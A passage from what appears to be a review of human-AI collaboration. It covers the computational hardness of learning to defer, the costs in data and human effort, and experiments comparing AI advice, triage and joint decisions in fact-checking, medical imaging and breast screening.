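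De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, proved that this problem is NP-hard for ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. If S is the set of cases that go to people, the task is to choose S and the weights w to minimise

Σ_{i in S} cᵢ + Σ_{i not in S} [(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²]

with at most n cases in S. Here cᵢ is the person's error on case i, xᵢ holds the features, yᵢ is the true value and λ sets the size of the penalty. Once S is fixed, a standard formula gives the best weights.

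The proof uses a special case in which the person never makes an error and λ is zero. Suppose a weighted sum fits all the true values exactly, except for at most n corrupted ones. The best choice is then to give the person the corrupted cases, but finding them is already known to be NP-hard.

De, Okati and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Human Assistance*, proved the same for margin-based classifiers, which draw a boundary between two classes and penalise training cases that are on the wrong side of it or too close to it.

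In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result for very simple models, in which the classifier and the router each divide the cases into two halfspaces with a single straight boundary. Even when some pair of boundaries would give a team that never makes an error, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP. That equality is thought very unlikely, since it would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Without a router, the equivalent problem is easy, because linear programming will find a single boundary that separates the classes perfectly whenever one exists.

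The proof uses a person who always answers "benign". The team then answers "malignant" only if the router keeps the case and the classifier labels it malignant, so the malignant cases must lie where two halfspaces overlap. Learning such an overlap from examples was already known to be hard. The difficulty does not come from complex human behaviour, since the person in the proof always gives the same answer.

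### What algorithms can do anyway

These are worst-case results, and approximate methods can still work well. For ridge regression, De and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that hands cases to humans one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the total loss. To choose 20 cases out of 100, it compares only 1,810 options. They prove a limit on how far the result can be from the best possible, provided that the human errors are small enough and the penalty on large weights is large enough.

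De and colleagues adapted the greedy approach to support vector machines, the best-known margin-based classifiers. The guarantee for the standard version weakens as the training set grows. In tests on medical data, though, they found that machines trained to share the work with people could outperform both machines trained to work alone and people working alone.

Okati and colleagues' algorithm trains a model on every case, finds the cases where people do better, retrains the model on the rest, and repeats. Under mild conditions, each step improves the team's performance on the training cases, but the process can settle on an arrangement that is better than similar ones but not the best possible. The algorithm also uses the true answers to divide the training cases. Those answers aren't known for a new patient, so engineers must train a separate router to imitate the division.

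For small problems, Mozannar and colleagues offer an exact method, a mixed-integer linear program. Each training case adds two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the classifier is wrong and one for whether the case goes to the person. A commercial solver can find the pair of boundaries with the fewest training errors, but the number of variables makes the method too slow for large datasets. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, its error rate was 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and a best possible rate of 7.5%.

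For larger problems, they propose a new surrogate loss. With q_y as the share that the model gives to the true class, q_defer as the share for "defer" and m as the person's answer, it is

loss = −2 log(q_y + 1{m = y} · q_defer)

In the surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag proposed earlier, the two shares appear in separate logarithms, so the loss penalises the model for not learning a case even if it defers that case to someone who is right. Here the shares are added before the logarithm is taken. If the doctor recognised a melanoma, raising either share can bring the loss to zero, so the model doesn't have to learn the cases it defers.

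If the available models include a perfect classifier and router, the pair that minimises this loss is also perfect. This is compatible with the hardness proof because the loss has many local minima, and training can get stuck in one that is not the lowest. In the simulations where a perfect solution existed, training found it anyway. Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense, which concerns perfectly flexible models. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that it is.

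How much this matters in practice depends on the person and the model. Mozannar and colleagues compared a version of the new loss with training the classifier and the model of the person's errors separately. The team's accuracy was:

| Test | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases with a perfect solution | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| Photographs, with a simulated expert on half the classes | 62.1% | 79.5% |
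| Photographs, with real human answers | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.8% | 97.6% |

Joint training helped greatly when a simulated expert was perfect on some cases and guessed on the rest, but it made almost no difference on these three tests with real people. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying separate training first. A clinic can therefore often avoid the hard problem with little loss in performance, unless its doctors' strengths are very uneven or its model is small.

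### Advice and exchange can also be hard to optimise

Showing a doctor the model's most probable diagnosis takes almost no computation, but finding the most useful short list of diagnoses is much harder. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which the person must choose from the list, and proves that finding the best list is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation when there are many classes (here, possible diagnoses).

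Finding the best list of options to show an expert is hard partly because that list may leave out the most probable answer. In one example, three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the first is true, the expert can only guess among the three. When either of the others is true, she recognises it 60% of the time and otherwise mistakes it for the first. With all three on the list, she is right 49% of the time. If the system removes the first diagnosis, she always recognises the other two and is right 60% of the time. Conformal prediction would not find this list, because it adds diagnoses in order of probability, starting with the most probable.

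A computer can check all 1,023 possible lists when there are ten classes, but with 40 classes there are about a trillion. De Toni and colleagues give a greedy algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of classes, and it found nearly optimal lists in their simulations.

Training the person can also be hard to optimise. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) studies how to choose examples that teach people when to rely on a model, and proves that a general version of this problem is NP-hard.

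A combining rule for a fixed model and a fixed person is far simpler. With ten classes, the confusion-matrix rule needs ten multiplications, a sum and ten divisions.

Exchange is at the other extreme. Even two parties may need many rounds to agree, and planning a series of actions together is harder still when each has private information. In larger groups, the reasoning itself can also be computationally hard. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies ideal reasoners who repeatedly tell their neighbours in a network which of two answers they think more likely.

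The first two steps are easy, because each reasoner can treat its neighbours' opening answers as independent evidence. After that, two neighbours may agree only because both listened to the same third party. Working out how much evidence their agreement provides is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem. It is hard even to tell whether a perfect reasoner would be almost certain of one answer or of the other.

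*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) proves that the calculations are still NP-hard when everyone announces exact probabilities. They become manageable if the network is transitive, meaning that everyone also hears the people their neighbours listen to. These results matter for a hospital where many doctors and models consult one another, but they do not apply directly to one doctor and one model.

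### How much there is to learn

A rule that is easy to compute may still need a lot of data. Suppose there are ten classes, and ignore all differences between cases of the same class. A full description of each form then requires the following:

| Form | What to estimate | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The error rates of the person and the model | 2 numbers |
| Combining rule | How often the person gives each answer, for each true class | 90 numbers |
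| Sequential, with advice | How often the person gives each final answer, for each true class and each piece of advice | 900 numbers |
| Exchange over two rounds | What each possible conversation implies about the true class | 10,000 transcripts |

The confusion matrix has 90 free entries because the ten rates for each true class add up to 1, leaving nine to estimate. With advice, there are 100 combinations of true class and advice, each with nine free rates, for a total of 900. In the exchange, each party speaks twice and chooses from ten possible messages each time, so there are 10,000 possible transcripts. A third round would raise this to a million.

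These counts lead to large differences in how much data is needed. Estimating an error rate of about 20% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 cases. Doing this for each of ten true classes takes about 2,500 cases, and doing it for each of the 100 combinations of class and advice takes at least 25,000. The last number would be higher in practice because a good model rarely gives some of the wrong advice.

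The figure for triage is misleadingly low, however. A router that has only two overall error rates can only send every case to whichever party is better. To be useful, it needs estimates of how those rates vary between kinds of case. Distinguishing 50 kinds takes 100 numbers, while separate confusion matrices for the same 50 kinds would take 4,500. Triage still needs fewer numbers, but only because it leaves out which errors people make.

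Many routers avoid the problem by not modeling the person at all. Huang and colleagues report that current methods mostly assess the model and give the person whatever cases seem too hard for it, partly because human ability depends on factors such as emotion and self-control that are hard to model. This requires less data, but it is abstention rather than deferral, because the router doesn't estimate whether the person would do better.

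The figure for advice, by contrast, overstates how much has to be estimated. A clinic can show its doctors a model's diagnoses without estimating any of the 900 numbers, and can measure the result with a single error rate. It needs all 900 only to predict what would happen if it changed the advice, for example by installing a different model.

Real methods reduce these numbers by making assumptions. A doctor who must choose from a short list could in principle behave differently for every list, which gives 40,970 free numbers with ten classes. De Toni and colleagues reduce this to the 90 in an ordinary confusion matrix by assuming that removing some answers leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. Under this assumption, a doctor who chooses "melanoma" three times as often as "mole" when she has a free choice will still do so when the list contains only those two. The assumption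 would be wrong if the list reminded her of a disease she had not considered.

Kerrigan and colleagues likewise assumed that people spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes, which is why ten labelled images could be enough. In the agreement protocol of Collina and colleagues, each party has to consider only the last message. With ten possible messages and two rounds, this leaves 310 combinations to check instead of 10,000 transcripts.

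The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Mozannar and colleagues point out that learning to defer is expensive because each training case needs both a person's answer and the truth, and establishing the truth may require several experts. They cite this expense as a reason to use simple linear models, which need fewer examples. DeSalvo and colleagues note that most theory on deferral assumes this information is already available or costs nothing to obtain.

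### How much work people do

The simplest measure of human effort is the number of answers people give. In the running example, a doctor and a model classify 100 images, and a router sends 20 of them to the doctor:

| Arrangement | Doctor's answers per 100 images |
|---|---|
| Doctor gives feedback on one image in ten | 10 |
| Triage | 20 |
| Doctor decides with advice | 100 |
| The same, with a first judgement before the advice | 200 |
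| Combining rule on every image | 100 |
| Combining rule on 20 selected images | 20 |
| Exchange until the two agree | 125 or more |

The figure for exchange assumes that the doctor and the model each give a first answer on every image. They disagree on 25 images, and the doctor has to reply at least once more on each of those.

Huang and colleagues write that joint and sequential cooperation require more human intervention than triage, and that it is unclear whether the results improve enough to justify the extra labour. The usual versions do require more, but a joint decision does not have to involve a person in every case. If a gated system like that of Zhang and colleagues needs the doctor's answer on only 20 images, it takes no more of her time than triage that sends her 20 images, even if it merges each of her answers with the model's.

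The number of answers is also an imperfect measure of time. De and colleagues count answers because people are often paid for each prediction, but a salaried doctor cares more about time. If the 20 images the router sends her are difficult and take three minutes each, triage takes an hour. If she can check the model's advice in 30 seconds, deciding all 100 cases takes 50 minutes. If she needs a minute for each, it takes 100 minutes and triage is faster. Someone who spends only 30 seconds on a case may also be approving the advice without checking it.

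The work of building the system counts too. Suppose the doctor has to label 1,000 images to train the router. Triage saves her 80 of every 100 readings, so the system has to process 1,250 images before it has saved her as much time as the labelling took. A busy clinic might reach that number in weeks, but for a rare disease it could take decades. She would have to repeat some of the labelling whenever the model changed or another doctor took over.

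### Is triage simpler than a joint decision?

The following ranks run from simplest (1) to most complex (4), with ties sharing a rank. They use the usual version of each form and, for computation, the difficulty of finding the best version. The model is fixed for advice and for the combining rule, while triage includes training the model for its share of the cases:

| Form | Structure | Computation | Learning | Human effort |
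|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequential, with advice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Combining rule | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exchange | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Triage is simpler than exchange in every sense, but its advantage over a combining rule is less clear. Triage usually takes much less human effort than a combining rule, and its structure is simpler because one party's answer is used unchanged.

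How the forms rank in computational complexity depends on what the clinic wants to build. With a fixed model, a router and a combining rule are both easy to compute. Training a model specifically for the cases routed to it is NP-hard in the settings above, whereas combining an off-the-shelf model's estimates with a doctor's takes a single formula. Training a model specifically for use with a combining rule would remove some of that simplicity.

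Joint decision-making can even require less learning than triage. Taking a simple average of two probabilities requires no estimate of either party's accuracy, while a deferral router requires some information about both. The average may be a poor rule, since calibration alone does not guarantee that it does at least as well as the less accurate party. But a clinic with plenty of doctors and no records of their past answers could start averaging immediately, whereas it would have to collect data for months before training a router.

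## Experiments that compare the forms

In most experiments on shared decisions, an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Only a few experiments compare this arrangement with triage or a joint decision on the same task. The larger body of evidence on advice provides a baseline for judging their results.

### The average effect of advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, to put accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale.

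The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they fell short of the better of the two parties by 0.23, a small but statistically significant loss. AI therefore usually helped people, but on average it would have been better still to use the stronger party alone. The size of the loss or gain depended on the task and on who was stronger:

| Condition | Combination compared with the better party |
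|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A similar pattern could arise if people mostly keep their own answers, because they then lose little accuracy if they are better than the AI and a lot if they are worse.

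These averages can't be used to rank the three forms. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the loss applies to machine-in-the-loop cooperation. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a sizeable loss to a large gain.

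*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and suggests that the experiments may also have given advice little chance to work. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

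When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human-AI combination outperformed the better of the two alone by an average of 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it fell short by 0.31. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Feedback can also be hard to provide in practice. For example, dermatologists do not biopsy every mole.

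Berger and colleagues add that statistically combining independent answers from people and AI has well-documented gains over using either alone. The disappointing average result for advice is therefore a poor guide to how well joint decisions work.

### Testing triage and assistance separately

Measuring the separate effects of triage and advice requires an experiment that varies both who decides and what the person sees. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) and updated their analysis in August 2026.

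Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement a probability x of being true. If the AI decides, it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). If a person sees x and then decides, let V(x) be the probability that the person is right. By the usual deferral rule, the statement should go to the person when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

V(x) includes any tendency people have to ignore good advice or to try less hard after seeing it, so the researchers could measure V(x) without first working out how people use advice.

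The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. For example, 0.7 must have the same effect whether it is the AI's exact estimate for one statement or the average for a group in which half the estimates are 0.5 and half are 0.9. If this holds, a single curve of accuracy against the probability shown can predict the accuracy of any policy for sharing the AI's estimates or letting the AI decide.

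In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements from a database built from Wikipedia. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning a further $20. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time. They outperformed the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, but outside that range they would have done better to copy it.

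Because the curve is roughly U-shaped and bends upwards throughout, showing people the AI's exact estimates is also at least as good as showing them an average of several estimates. People were right about 73% of the time when the AI's estimate was 0.24 and 79% when it was 0.81, for an average of 76%. If they had seen only the midpoint, about 0.53, in both cases, the curve implies they would have been right about 63% of the time.

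In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The last column of the table averages human time over all statements, including those the AI decided alone:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, with the AI's estimate shown to people | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Triage, without the estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
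| People decide everything, with the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with one of three coarse estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, without the estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The AI alone would be right 73.3% of the time, so both versions of triage achieved complementarity. People who decided everything with the AI's help were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Triage without assistance was more accurate than assistance without triage and took about a third as much human time.

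The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements the AI is confident about also tend to be easier for people, which the method's main assumption doesn't account for.

### Why assistance added almost nothing to triage

The AI's estimate raised accuracy by 3.5 points when people decided every statement, but by 0.2 points when they decided only the ones that triage sent them. The 0.2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

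This is because triage leaves people with the statements on which the estimate is least informative. A confident estimate, such as 0.95, could improve a person's answer a great deal, but the AI decides those statements itself. For the rest, the estimate is close to 0.5, and a person learns little from seeing 0.45 instead of 0.57. V(x) is nearly flat in this range, so accuracy hardly changes with the estimate.

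People also made poor use of the AI's confident estimates, which is why it helped to let the AI decide those cases. Participants were overconfident in their own judgement, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that removing this overconfidence would raise assisted people's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI would add only 0.1.

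Professionals may respond differently. In an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in their own evidence. A hospital would therefore have to measure V(x) with its own doctors before using the same thresholds.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of what a combining rule could add. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the truth from the AI's probability and the participant's own. The model was right 75.3% of the time, about the same as triage with assistance, but it needed a person's answer on every statement. The participants had already seen the AI's estimate, so their answers weren't independent of it. Still, the result suggests that triage captured nearly all of the available benefit on this task with much less human work.

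### The same calculation with a stronger AI

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model in mid-2026. They kept the original V(x) and replaced only the AI's estimates, using a sample of 5,000 statements:

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything, with advice | Triage with advice | Share sent to people |
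|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The advantage of triage over the AI alone fell from about 2.3 points to 0.4. People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but most of those statements are near the edge of the range where people do better, so people and the AI are almost equally accurate on them. Having people decide everything now lowers accuracy by more than three points. This fits the theory that, as AI improves, giving advice to people who use it imperfectly eventually performs worse than automation.

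No new participants were tested, so these figures assume that V(x) is the same for a different AI. This may overstate how much people would help. A statement that Sol is still uncertain about after a web search is probably harder than one that GPT-4o was uncertain about without it, and people would be searching the same web. The accuracy figures for Sol may also be too low. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. Both problems suggest that people would add even less than the table implies.

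### Showing people the evidence

A person who sees a probability near 0.5 learns that the AI is unsure, but not what it found. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied more informative help with fact verification, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

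The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of online raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters. Sending those sentences to the raters corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

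Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's output. The full output, with reasoning and verdicts, helped greatly when the AI was right, raising accuracy on the 280 sentences to about 86%. When the AI was wrong, the full output made raters significantly less accurate than they were without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Showing raters only the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's verdict, worked better. When the verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for raters without help, a difference that could be due to chance. This was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The AI can select good quotations and still reach a poor verdict, so a person who sees only the quotations may draw a better conclusion.

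In a further experiment, a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. This brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than triage with unassisted raters. By contrast, the fact-checking participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gained almost nothing from the AI's probability.

Some of those two points may reflect practice, because Jain and colleagues measured the unassisted raters first and the same people could join the later experiment. In another round, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and triage with their votes scored 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with confidence scores made raters less accurate. A team that starts with inexperienced raters may therefore need to reduce or change the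 help it gives them as they improve.

### When low confidence picks out the wrong cases

Triage by confidence worked in that study because people outperformed the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. Xu and colleagues tested whether it would work for a wider range of tasks, using the mixed set of 1,886 questions from nine sources described earlier. They left one source out of the routing tests because the AI answered nearly all the questions from that source correctly, and they used 952 of the remaining questions for the final results.

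GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of these questions, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so the rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. A study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect.

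The main problem was that the questions the AI was unsure about were usually hard for people too. In a test group of 122 low-confidence questions, people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so handing all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. In top-2 assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The explanations helped when they gave people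 something easy to check, such as which part of a long text to read.

In subtask delegation, the AI split each question into about nine parts on average and asked people for help with those where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined the parts into a final answer. This process is closer to a joint decision than to ordinary triage.

Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It did not change on deception and fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. Each figure comes from only a handful of questions. Accuracy on deception did not improve because the AI's subtasks left out the main question. If a suspicious conversation was about gardening, for instance, the AI produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the other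 AI was behaving deceptively, so people had no chance to judge that.

On the full set of 952 questions, routing with either kind of assistance was no better than routing without it. The results for the three studies that tested triage both with and without assistance are:

| Study | AI alone | Triage, people unassisted | Triage, people assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 73.3% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
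| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

The AI was more accurate than people in all three studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest losses from advice in that situation. Triage avoided those losses, partly because a router with a well-chosen threshold can leave nearly everything to the AI. The rules that Xu and colleagues tested left 93% to 99% of questions to it. Assistance made a clear difference only when people received evidence they could judge for themselves.

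GPT-5-mini is well behind the models of late 2026, so its scores are out of date. A stronger model would make fewer errors for people to correct, though it might also recognise its errors better. The raters were members of the public, and scientists would probably have contributed more on the science questions.

### Calling in a second doctor

A joint decision can also involve several people, not all of whom are consulted on every case. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared such an arrangement with two kinds of advice in four medical studies.

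In the first arrangement, doctors saw the AI's advice from the start. In the second, they gave their own answer first, saw the advice and then made a final decision. In the joint arrangement, which the researchers call displacement, a doctor and the AI answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second doctor who has seen neither answer decides, which amounts to a majority vote of three.

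If H is the accuracy of each doctor, A is the accuracy of the AI and their errors are independent, the expected accuracy is

HA + [H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A] × H

The first term is the share of cases that the first doctor and the AI both get right. The term in brackets is the share that only one of them gets right, and the second doctor is right on a fraction H of those. If each doctor is right on 80% of cases and the AI on 85%, the overall accuracy is 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.80, or about 91%.

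In the invented example, both parties are right on 70 of the 100 images and disagree on 25. If a second doctor settled 80% of the disagreements correctly, the team would get 90 images right and require 125 human readings. But the images they disagree on are likely to be harder than average. If she settled only 60% correctly, the team would get 85 right, no better than the model alone.

The four studies produced the following accuracies. The researchers tested advice from the start only for knee scans and heart traces:

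| Arrangement | Knee MRI scans | Heart traces (ECG) | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice from the start | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Advice after a first judgement | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second doctor settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The second-doctor arrangement scored highest in three of the four studies. It needed between 126 and 139 human judgements per 100 cases, compared with 100 when advice was given from the start and 200 when doctors had to answer twice. It did badly on the heart traces, where participants were right only 54% of the time on their own, so they were poor judges of disagreements.

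Two studies compared showing advice from the start with asking for a first judgement before showing it, and advice from the start worked better in both. On the heart traces, the difference was 16 points. Like the physician trial by Everett and colleagues, these results are evidence that a first judgement does not always improve the final one.

The second-doctor results are less certain than they appear in the table, because Cabitza and colleagues simulated the second doctor by drawing at random from answers that participants had already given without advice. A real second doctor might realise that she was seeing only disputed cases and behave differently. The researchers also based the margin of error on the number of simulated decisions, so running the simulation for longer would shrink the margin without adding any information about doctors.

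This arrangement also involves an extra person, so some of its advantage may come from having two doctors, with or without an AI. A fairer test would include a group in which a second and third doctor checked the first without AI.

The formula predicted the results well for three of the studies but overestimated them for the endoscopy videos, where it gave 89% and the simulation gave 85%. This is probably because people and the AI tended to fail on the same videos. When the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, and nobody calls the second doctor.

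### Control and moral load

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, used a simulated pandemic to study how an arrangement affects the person in it, which accuracy does not measure. Participants did triage in the medical sense, deciding which patients receive scarce care. They had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients, and had to send everyone else home for treatment.

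The 21 participants, none of whom had a medical background, first made the decisions alone. They then worked with a software agent in three ways, in random order:

- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant chose some patients for the agent to handle and decided the others.
- The agent decided about every patient, following rules based on the guidelines and on moral preferences the participant had stated beforehand.

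The first design is sequential cooperation. The second is triage in the sense used for human–AI decisions, with the person routing the cases. In the third, the person can influence decisions only before the first patient arrives.

A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest when the participant and the agent divided the patients, and second highest when the agent gave advice. When the agent decided everything, compliance was not significantly better than when participants worked alone. More simulated patients survived under the first two designs than under the third.

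Participants reported a lower moral load when the agent decided everything. For example, they were less likely to say they had faced choices they would be reluctant to make in real life. They also liked this design least, and several told the experimenter they felt less involved. Yet their ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs. The study had only 21 participants, so it could have missed a real difference. But a person's sense of control may also be a poor guide to how much influence they have.

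The results for guidelines and survival depend partly on this particular agent. It followed fixed rules, while many participants learnt to keep a bed free for sicker patients who might arrive later. A more capable agent could plan ahead too. Practice may also have improved the scores with the agent, because everyone completed the round without it first. Practice would not explain the differences between the three designs, since their order was random.

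### A breast-screening trial that combines sorting and advice

The largest of these tests, a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women, took place in ordinary medical practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in much of Europe.

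In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also helped the radiologists by showing them the score and marking suspicious areas. As in the earlier screening example, this sorting divides work only among radiologists, who decide every case.

Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the group without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's report on the full results (2026).

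The trial compared the whole package with standard practice, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting and how much from assistance. The reduced workload must come mainly from sorting, since most mammograms had one reader instead of two. One reader would not normally be expected to find more cancers than two, so the higher detection rate probably came more from the scores and marks. But sorting may also have helped, because radiologists might concentrate harder when they know that a mammogram is high-risk or that nobody else will read it.

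A trial could separate the two effects with four groups: standard double reading, sorting alone, assistance alone, and both together. Researchers would have to hide the sorting from the radiologists in the sorting-alone group. If those radiologists knew that only high-risk mammograms went to two readers, they could infer something about the AI's score from the number of readers, so the sorting would become a form of advice.

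## Why the simpler forms dominated early work

Experiments with people have mostly studied AI advice, while research on algorithms has paid more attention to triage. Joint decisions are uncommon in both.

### What the paper counts measure

Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, reviewed 105 studies from 2013 to June 2023 in which people made decisions with an AI's help. Some studies tested more than one arrangement, so the researchers analysed 131 sequences of steps between person and AI:

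| What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer appears together with the case | 67 |
| The AI's answer appears after the person's first judgement | 28 |
| The person requests help | 25 |
| The AI gives related information but no answer | 16 |
| The person adjusts or corrects the AI | 9 |
| One party can delegate the decision to the other | 9 |
| The AI guides the person through a dialogue | 6 |

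The first four rows, which contain most of the sequences, are forms of machine-in-the-loop cooperation. In 14 of the 25 sequences, people requested the AI's solution itself, but they could decide without it in only three of those 14, so requesting help gave them less freedom than one might expect. One other study averaged independent answers from a person and an AI, which is the simplest kind of joint decision.

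For their survey of learning methods, Punzi and colleagues selected 37 papers on rejection (also called abstention), 63 on deferral and 15 on "learning together", in which a person and a model respond to each other's reasoning.

Neither count precisely measures how common each form is. A sequence can appear in several rows of the table, and the rows add up to 160. Gomez and colleagues also left out papers without human participants, which excluded deferral algorithms tested only on existing data. They left out robots and games, where people and machines often act together over time.

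Punzi and colleagues gathered about 150 papers on abstention and chose 100 that represented the range of solutions. For learning together, they searched for keywords and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They favoured highly cited papers, which gives older topics an advantage. The ratio of 100 to 15 therefore depends partly on how they chose the papers, and learning together is only a rough proxy for joint decisions. They did not formally survey human oversight, so they have no comparable figure for advice.

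The two counts come from different kinds of research, whose requirements explain much of the contrast between them. Researchers running user studies need to give participants something to respond to, and advice serves that purpose, while those writing methods papers need a quantity to optimise and data to measure it on, both of which triage provides.

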